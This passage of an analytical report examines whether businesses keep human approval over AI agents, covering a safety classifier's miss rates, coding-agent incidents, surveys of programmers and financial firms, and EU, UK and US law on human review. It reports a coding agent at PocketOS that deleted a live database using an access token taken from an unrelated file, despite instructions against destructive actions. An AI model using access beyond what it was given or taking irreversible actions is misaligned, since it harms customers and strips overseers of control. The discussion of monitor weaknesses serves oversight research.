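Some of these misses come from making the check more convenient. The check has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. By itself, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, but raised the miss rate to 17%. A buyer who cared only about safety would have used only the first stage, but most programmers would probably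 have switched that version off.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Adding the testers' review to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the wire-transfer example, a reviewer who adds so little is worth paying only when more than about $88,000, rather than $1,000, is at stake. An engineer responsible for a live database would presumably add more than a paid tester who had nothing at stake.

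Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This gap may be weaker evidence for auto mode's check than it seems, because programmers may switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as the optimists expect. Manual sessions would then contain more of these actions even if manual approval works well.

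Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the programmer Simon Willison distrusts AI-based defences against hidden malicious instructions because they don't behave the same way every time. He prefers sandboxes, which enforce fixed limits. The AI check may also make the same mistakes as the agent, since both are Claude models. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but this won't help when both models misunderstand the same request.

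Even with these results, Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. At launch, it said the check was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August 2026 it advised people to keep reviewing such changes by hand. That advice can be consistent with a study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands, because sitting down to check one change to a live system is very different from clicking through a fiftieth prompt.

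The seller also caused much of the recent loosening. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans, while large companies had to opt in at first so that their administrators could review it. That suggests Anthropic expected large buyers to be more careful, as the argument from self-interest implies. Programmers who never change their settings have accepted Anthropic's choice. But auto mode gives programmers who had been bypassing prompts altogether more control over the agent than they had before.

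### Two deleted databases

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of an online course platform, an accident he described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud, and let it run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Claude had recommended keeping the website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

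Terraform keeps a record of what it has built. Grigorev had left that record on an old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old record across. The agent loaded the record, which described the live course platform, and used Terraform to destroy everything it listed. This deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

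A permission prompt probably wouldn't have prevented this. Grigorev saw the agent propose the command and let it continue because it sounded logical. He didn't know which record Terraform was using, and the proposed command didn't show it.

Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. Grigorev now reviews every plan by hand, personally runs anything destructive and doesn't let agents run Terraform commands. Grigorev also added deletion protection and separate backups, with a daily test that they work.

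The second accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor's agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

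The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced this rule. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Railway already had this delay on its website, but not on the older interface the agent used.

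In the first case, the user took back control. In the second, the supplier, Railway, made the error reversible, which also protects customers who still let their agents run unsupervised.

These accidents can't show how often agents cause serious damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the reported incidents it analysed did high or critical damage and 31% involved data loss, but people rarely report an agent that deletes something unimportant.

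### Reversible errors or convenience?

An optimist could reply that programmers loosen control because most coding errors are easy to undo. Version control keeps earlier copies of the code, so a programmer can discard a bad edit in seconds. On this view, programmers still keep the prompts on where an agent can do lasting damage.

Programmers' survey answers support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights. About 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Only 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, but respondents ticked every statement that applied, so the others didn't necessarily deny it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of 203 developers wanted the agent to check with them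 before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Some engineers keep tighter control when more is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health won't let auto mode approve messages to other people, which are also hard to take back. But Anthropic published these customer stories to promote auto mode, so they don't show how common such habits are.

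Other answers to the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, suggest that developers of higher-stakes systems review agents' actions less closely. The survey asked how often developers approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing live systems, without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The 65 developers who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported doing so more often than the others for six of the seven types.

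This contradicts the claim that buyers keep tighter control in uses where more is at stake, and it is hard to explain as a case where errors do little harm. But the evidence is only one survey of volunteers describing their own habits. Developers of safety-critical systems may also use agents more, or rely on tests that catch errors before release.

In the same survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%. As the optimists expect, fewer developers gave agents high autonomy in security and compliance work (39%) than in testing (53%). But developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards.

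Programmers may also choose convenience over control when their agents can reach live systems. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work, although their agents could access live databases. Two of the agents later deleted tables from live systems. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to replace them, so no harm was done, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

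Both readings can be right if programmers judge the stakes by how a request looks rather than by what the agent can reach. They check a command to delete files because it looks dangerous, but a job in a staging environment looks safe to them even if a nearby file contains a token for the live database. The claim across uses would then hold for the risks programmers notice, and accidents like the one at PocketOS would come from risks they miss.

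However, reversibility is a poor explanation for why so many programmers added broad permission rules in 2026, because they could undo bad edits long before they had agents. Better agents and impatience are more likely reasons.

Hearing about problems with agents doesn't seem to make programmers more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

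## What firms say about the freedom they give AI

Financial firms are a better test of the optimists' expectation than programmers, because a bad payment is usually harder to undo than a bad code edit. Few publish details of how they supervise their agents, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. UK firms say they keep agents almost entirely away from trades and payments, as the optimists would expect. But nearly half let agents take some actions within set rules, and the surveys can't yet show whether firms are loosening control.

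### Agents that advise and agents that act

The most useful survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They described what their agents could do:

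| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | Recommendation only |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Monitoring or full autonomy |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% | Prior approval, but only for those actions |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Monitoring or full autonomy |

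The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. The 2% in the bottom row is two firms.

The 2% figure can leave out firms whose agents act without approval. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay any invoice below £500 from a list of known suppliers. The firm would probably put this agent in the second row, since it follows predefined rules. But if nobody approves the payments or watches them go out, the agent is fully autonomous in the sense used so far, although the rules limit how much it can lose. The share of firms that let agents take at least some actions without prior approval may therefore be closer to 46% than to 2%.

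Firms' answers about particular jobs are better evidence that buyers keep tighter control over uses where more is at stake. Agents for coding and office productivity were the most common. Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including those that planned to. For sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the share was no more than 9%, even including firms that planned to start in the coming year. Firms seem to give agents less to do where a mistake would cause more harm.

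These firms are mostly being cautious by not using agents at all, so the survey can't show whether they will insist on approving every payment once they have a payment agent, or are waiting until they trust agents enough to skip approval. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers agent use limited in the functions the financial system depends on.

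The Bank of England doesn't seem to expect human approval of every agent action to last. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to oversee everything agents do, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### Plenty of policies, less monitoring

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept less human approval if firms replaced it with good monitoring, but the survey gives them less support on this point. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Testing for leaks and periodic reviews were about equally common.

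We don't know whether the firms that skip monitoring are the same ones that let agents act. If half the firms monitor and 46% let agents act within rules, anywhere from almost none to all of that 46% could be monitoring their agents. "Ongoing monitoring" may also mean checking once a month that a model is still accurate, which wouldn't stop an agent halfway through a bad batch of payments.

Firms are also buying more of their important AI systems from other companies. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53%. Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters to its customers, decisions and solvency.

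Based on these percentages, a bought system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to have high materiality in 2026. In 2024 the two were almost equally likely. So firms have come to rely on outside suppliers most where the stakes are highest, which would be surprising if they were tightening their own control there.

A bank can approve each action of a bought agent as easily as each action of one it built, but approval is less useful when the reviewer doesn't understand the system. In all, 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Model risk management is the set of procedures by which a bank lists, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on, and 54% of firms said they had trouble applying it to bought models.

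In the cost model, this lowers d, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. A supplier may well know its product better than any bank could, and may test it more thoroughly, but it doesn't bear most of the loss when the product makes a bad loan unless the contract requires it to.

### Two figures of 2%

The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 2% of AI use cases made decisions fully autonomously. In 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show whether autonomy changed over the two years. The first is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms.

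Suppose 105 firms have 20 AI systems each, and 42 of the 2,100 systems (2%) are fully autonomous. The share of firms with at least one fully autonomous system could be anywhere from 3%, if the 42 are concentrated in as few firms as possible, to 40%, if each is at a different firm. The share of firms can therefore rise while the share of systems falls, or the reverse.

The percentage of firms is easy to confuse with the percentage of use cases. In the 2024 report, the subtitle of the chart on automated decisions refers to a percentage of firms, but the text gives percentages of use cases.

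The surveys also differ in scope, since the 2024 figure covers every kind of AI and the 2026 figure covers only agents. The most common kind in 2024 was gradient boosting, a statistical technique that combines many small decision trees to produce a score or prediction. A fraud filter that automatically blocks a card could count as fully autonomous in 2024 without being an agent. The regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between their surveys.

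In 2024, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. This design applies tighter human control to the critical decisions within a single use, as buyers are claimed to do across uses, provided that the system can tell which decisions are critical.

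Even where the two surveys report the same measure, the mix of systems has changed. Wraight reports that firms rated about 7% of their systems as high materiality in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of high-materiality systems rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, with firms adding minor systems much faster than important ones. Operations and IT, where minor systems were already common, grew from around 22% of all systems to about 31%.

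Such a change in the mix can by itself raise or lower the autonomous share. Any share of systems also depends heavily on the largest firms. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total in 2026, so a policy change at a few banks could look like a change across the industry.

### How 93% and 2% can both be right

A survey published in June 2026 seems to contradict the regulators' results, including the Bank's figure of 2%. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy.

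Wording could explain most of the gap. The 93% is the share of firms that gave agents an unspecified degree of autonomy, while the Bank's 2% covers only the most autonomous category. The Bank's figure is also a share of all 105 firms, including those without agents.

If acting within predefined rules counts as autonomy, the UK answers can be roughly compared with the 93%. Of the 84 firms with agents, 48 had agents that acted within predefined rules, 23 had conditionally autonomous agents and two had broadly autonomous ones. Between 57% and 87% of the 84 therefore gave at least one agent autonomy, depending on how much these groups overlap. The two surveys then differ by 6 to 36 percentage points, rather than 91. The gap is larger if the Alliance defined autonomy more strictly.

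Both surveys suggest that most financial firms with AI agents let them take some actions without approval, though very few firms, at least in the UK, give them broad freedom. This is evidence against the popular version of the optimists' claim, in which a person approves everything an agent does at a bank. It is consistent with the version in which firms remove approval from minor actions first, but neither survey's figures show which actions agents can take without approval.

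Surveys differ on how many firms have agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance ran a global survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the British law firm Burges Salmon, describes what appears to be the same survey, in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only around 21% had got past the pilot stage.

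The UK figure of 80% may be so much higher because the regulators asked later, because UK firms are ahead, or because even a coding assistant in the IT department counted. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% consists mostly of fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services), which use specialised products with built-in regulatory rules and risk limits. These limits let firms trust the products with more autonomy in repetitive, well-defined tasks. If so, the firms that have gone furthest with agents rely on limits set in advance, much as programmers rely on sandboxes.

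### Who answers and who asks

All these surveys rely on managers to describe their own firms, and managers may not know how much freedom their firm's AI has. In 2024, 46% of UK firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. They also listed embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over the next three years. A manager answering a survey may leave out an agent that a supplier added to accounting software in a routine update.

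UK firms also had a reason to sound careful, because their supervisors were asking the questions. The regulators published the 2024 results anonymously, but that wouldn't reassure a bank that wanted to hide an unsupervised payment agent from its supervisor. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey was voluntary. Firms with something to hide could therefore ignore it, and those with well-organised AI departments probably found it easier to complete.

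The sample is also small. Even if the 105 firms had been chosen at random, finding two with broadly autonomous agents would be consistent with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to almost 7%, so a later survey that found 5% would not be good evidence of a rise.

Surveys from the security industry have the opposite bias. Many members of the Cloud Security Alliance sell security products, and such companies often pay for its surveys. These companies benefit when buyers worry about uncontrolled agents. That doesn't make the 93% figure false, but it is a good reason to ask how much autonomy the surveyed firms gave their agents before treating the figure as alarming.

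*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger survey that calls for the same caution. Over half of its 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. But almost any manager would agree that their controls could work better, however good they already were. And "can act on its own" covers an agent that schedules meetings as well as one that moves money, so a firm could give that answer whether the stakes were low or high.

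Wu and colleagues asked software developers about stakes directly, and those who worked on safety-critical systems reported less close review. A bank's risk managers might answer very differently, but the financial surveys don't include the question.

### The table nobody has published

Testing the claim across uses requires knowing how many systems act without approval at each level of materiality. The Bank's 2024 results report materiality and autonomy separately. Firms rated 16% of use cases as high materiality, 22% as medium and 62% as low, and 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. Out of 1,000 use cases, 160 would be high materiality and 20 would be fully autonomous. If materiality and autonomy were unrelated, about three use cases would be both. The optimists' claim implies fewer than three, but the published figures are compatible with any number from 0 to 20.

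Even that table would have a weakness, because each firm rates its own systems. The Bank's definition covers the number of customers affected, the system's importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. A system that wrongly refuses a few hundred mortgages could therefore get a low rating. The definition also doesn't cover what happens when many firms' systems fail together. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee worries about agents at different institutions reacting to similar information, which could speed up deposit withdrawals even if every agent worked as intended.

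The nearest substitute in the 2024 report is a comparison between types of AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, made up 17% of all use cases. Firms rated 12% of foundation model use cases as high materiality, which implies about 17% for other kinds of AI. So firms were somewhat less likely to use foundation models, the newest and least predictable kind of AI, in their most important work.

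That could reflect caution, but it could also reflect what the technology is good for. Insurers and lenders mostly need to predict claims and defaults from tables of numbers, which gradient boosting does well and cheaply. A chatbot is more useful for summarising documents, a job firms would rate as less important whether or not AI did it.

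## Where the law requires a human decision

When the law requires a human decision, a buyer's compliance doesn't show what it would have chosen otherwise, and the buyer may stop using human decisions when the law changes. But the law may reflect what the public wants. A patient can't choose the software that an insurer uses to judge claims, so voting for a law may be the only way to demand a human decision. Human control could then last because voters, rather than buyers, want it.

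But the law requires less human approval than one might expect. In December 2026, none of the main rules on automated decisions in the EU, the UK, California or Colorado simply requires a lender to have a person approve every loan refusal. Most of them let the AI decide, provided that the applicant can ask for a person afterwards. (Rules on banks' models, credit notices and medical devices restrict AI in other ways.)

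### One refused loan under three kinds of rule

Suppose a bank's AI system decides to refuse someone a $10,000 loan. A law could give people control over the refusal in three ways:

- Approval of each decision: a loan officer has to agree before the bank sends the refusal.
- Ability to intervene: the system can send the refusal by itself, but a competent employee must be able to stop or reverse it.
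- Review on request: the refusal stands unless the applicant asks for a person to reconsider it.

The first is prior approval. The second is monitoring if someone is watching, and the third is full autonomy with a right of appeal.

Whether approval protects applicants best depends on the reviewer. In the invented figures below, the system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A fifth of those wrongly refused and a tenth of the rest ask for a review. The person who handles their requests catches more errors than a loan officer would, because applicants can point out what the system got wrong.

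| Rule | Refusals a person checks | Wrong refusals among them | Share caught | Applicants helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a careful officer | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Approval by a rubber stamp | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Ability to intervene, with one refusal in ten checked | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Review on request | 110 | 20 | 75% | 15 |

Review on request helps three times as many people as a rubber stamp, with about a ninth of the reviews. But it doesn't help the 80 wrongly refused applicants who never ask for a review, and it works only for decisions that can be corrected later, which many wire transfers cannot.

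### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. They apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as credit scoring, exam marking, software that sorts CVs, and safety components of critical infrastructure.

Annex III gives the full list for uses outside regulated products. In finance, it covers assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. In infrastructure, it covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

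This list covers harm to people's health, safety and rights. It doesn't include agents that send a company's wire transfers or trade bonds, however much the company could lose. Legislators have concentrated on losses that fall on other people, which the buyer in the cost model has the least reason to prevent. Payment agents are therefore a better place than credit scoring to look for voluntary caution by buyers.

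Article 14 requires sellers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires buyers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Buyers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk.

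Neither article requires anyone to approve each loan refusal. A bank's system could refuse applicants on its own as long as a trained employee was overseeing it and could step in. Article 14 requires prior approval only when a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, identifies someone. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police, border and asylum uses are exempt.

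None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

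The same regulation keeps the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but narrows their scope. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission can also exempt products from parts of the Act, including Article 14, where other EU laws give equal protection.

A grace period could matter more. If a seller puts a credit-scoring system on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This rewards sellers for releasing old designs before the deadline. But AI products change quickly, so many sellers will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

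The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release describes the amendments as simplification that keeps the main provisions and the risk-based approach. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the EU has mostly gained time and objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Neither view suggests that the EU has given up on human oversight, but companies have had no chance to show whether they would comply with the oversight requirements.

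### Solely automated decisions in the EU and the UK

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the refused loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

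Lenders can rely on the contract exception if they can show that automation is necessary, which is debatable when a person could make the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the exception should apply even in those cases.

The word "solely" also gives lenders a reason to have an employee approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes part in the decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Under their guidelines, token involvement doesn't count, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

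The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, the score falls under Article 22 even when a loan officer signs off on the refusal.

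The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, makes the dispute about "solely" less important for loans. It lets applicants demand an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if an employee also took part. If an applicant asks for a review, the lender can therefore no longer avoid a real one by adding a nominal reviewer.

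The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make most solely automated decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

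British lenders that relied on the contract exception already had to offer human review on request when they refused a loan, and they still do. The law has changed more for British companies that couldn't use an exception and had to put a person in the process. They can now remove that person, and the number that do will be a good indication of how many had kept people on decisions only because of Article 22.

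### California and Colorado

The clearest rule requiring prior approval is California's SB 1120. Since January 2025, it has barred a health insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that. California had reserved such refusals for clinicians long before insurers had modern AI, and SB 1120 prevents software from taking over those decisions.

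The rule covers only refusals, so insurers can still automate approvals. This requires human control where an error would hurt the patient, whereas an insurer protecting only its own money would check the approvals. The law also makes no exception for very accurate AI. In the cost model, a buyer stops requiring human approval once errors become rare enough, but a law like this requires a clinician to decide until legislators change it. Arizona, Texas and other states passed similar laws in 2025.

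California's general rules on automated decisions are much looser. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), companies must comply from 1 January 2027 if their technology substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and lending. They can either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with some exceptions.

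A company can avoid these duties by involving a person in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the AI's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is a better test than the word "solely" alone. But a company that fails the test only has to offer an opt-out or an appeal, so the rule still doesn't require a person to approve decisions in advance.

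California's rules often won't cover the refused loan, even though lending is on the list, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal financial privacy law. That data probably includes most of what people put in a bank loan application.

Colorado's law does cover lending. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and in May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though the xAI case could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

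If an automated system materially influences a refusal, an applicant in Colorado can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not simply default to that output. Few other laws define review so precisely. Colorado also exempts low-stakes and routine decisions, so the law itself provides for more human control in uses where more is at stake.

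However, the lender has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that it isn't reasonable to spend $50 reviewing the refusal of a $300 loan, even if the applicant needs the $300 to keep a car and a job. The 2024 law had instead required human review of appeals where it was technically feasible, a requirement that is much harder for a company to avoid by citing the cost.

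In December 2026, the rules for the refused loan stand as follows:

| Law | What the applicant gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request, if the lender relies on the contract or consent exception | In force |
| EU consumer credit directive | Explanation and human review on request | Due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A trained person who oversees the system and can override it | Starts 2 December 2027 |
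| UK data protection law | Human intervention on request | In force |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Often nothing, because of the exemption for financial data | Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | Starts 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it |

### Whether a mandate produces real review

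In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that assign people to check government algorithms. He argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame instead of the people who chose the software.

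The experiments on automation bias, including the Joint Research Centre's, support the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected without the promise of oversight. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, and then to put the plan up for public review.

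Defenders of mandates can reply that the law doesn't have to accept nominal review. Colorado and California define what counts as human review, and courts can enforce a definition. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as solely automated.

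Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service there, €5 million in 2024 for violations that included its automated treatment of riders. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it automatically refused credit card applications from people with good credit and failed to explain the refusals properly. The Hamburg case was about explanation, and the Uber case depended on what the company could prove about its process. Nobody in either case had to measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

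This gap is serious because a reviewer can meet every condition in the Colorado definition and still miss most errors. None of the laws described here explicitly requires companies to test their reviewers with planted errors, although that would be a direct way to distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve without checking.

Colorado's draft rules show how hard it is to tell from a decision alone whether a person really reviewed it. The law applies only if the AI's output materially influenced the decision. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the output and made a decision consistent with it. A company could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

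Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate AI would trigger the presumption, which would discourage companies from using human reviewers at all. Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little, as with programmers and permission prompts. But without a presumption, the state would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking, while the company can much more easily keep records of what the reviewer looked at.

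Crenshaw also objects that the draft's rule on human review is more prescriptive than the law, which he says requires only a trained person with authority to override the AI's output. But the law also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to that output, and these requirements are the most likely to prevent approval without real review.

Tech, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general in October to revisit the draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy group, and other consumer advocates asked for stronger ones. The business groups' resistance is some evidence that buyers are not eager to pay for careful review of refusals. But trade groups oppose many kinds of paperwork, and much of the Chamber's letter is about deadlines and data disclosures rather than human review.

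Enforcement may be light in any case. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". A lender whose reviewers are merely careless probably faces little risk of enforcement.

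### Tighter or looser since 2025

On balance, the changes of 2025 and 2026 loosened rules that legislators had already passed. The EU postponed its oversight duties by a year or more and narrowed what counts as a safety component. It also softened a general duty to train staff in AI, so companies no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The UK removed most of its restrictions on solely automated decisions. Colorado dropped mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The US federal government has added to the pressure on states with an executive order challenging their AI laws, according to another firm, Lowenstein Sandler.

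The main exceptions are health insurance in the US, where several states have tightened control over refusals, and consumer credit in the EU. California's general rules and Colorado's replacement law will also create duties that companies didn't have in 2024. In parts of the US, the rules due in January 2027 are therefore tighter than those in force in January 2025, even though Colorado's new law is weaker than the one it replaced.

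Laws may not keep human control in place as buyers loosen it. Legislators in the EU and Colorado weakened or delayed their rules before companies had to follow them, partly because compliance costs too much. Buyers in the cost model drop human approval for the same reason. The rule that only clinicians may refuse care has lasted better. It protects people from a harm they easily understand, and it was already law before AI made it expensive to keep.

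## How large banks use generative AI and agents

For fifteen years, US regulators gave banks detailed guidance on checking the models they relied on. In April 2026 they replaced it with looser guidance that leaves out generative AI and AI agents. If the old guidance was the only reason banks were careful with agents, they would likely have become less careful after the change. Large banks' public statements suggest that people still make the important decisions. But examiners kept asking about AI and several alarming incidents followed, so it is hard to tell how much of this caution is the banks' own choice.

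### How a bank checks a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the old guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed's reference number. It described a series of checks called model risk management, which two hypothetical systems can illustrate. The first is a credit model that estimates how likely a card applicant is to default and rejects anyone above 8%. The second is a language model that drafts replies to customers' letters for an employee to edit and send.

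The bank first lists both systems in an inventory, with the purpose of each and the person responsible for it. It then ranks them by importance. The credit model goes near the top because thousands of lending decisions depend on it. The letter tool goes lower, unless its letters explain why the bank refused someone a loan.

Next, people who didn't build the systems validate them. They can test the credit model by comparing its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, its estimates are too low. The letter tool is harder to test because there is no single correct reply. Validators might read 500 drafts and look for serious mistakes, such as promising a refund that the bank doesn't owe. If the tool makes such a mistake once in 1,000 letters, there is a 61% chance that the 500 drafts contain none. At that rate, a bank that sends 100,000 letters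 a year would send about 100 bad ones, minus any that the employee catches.

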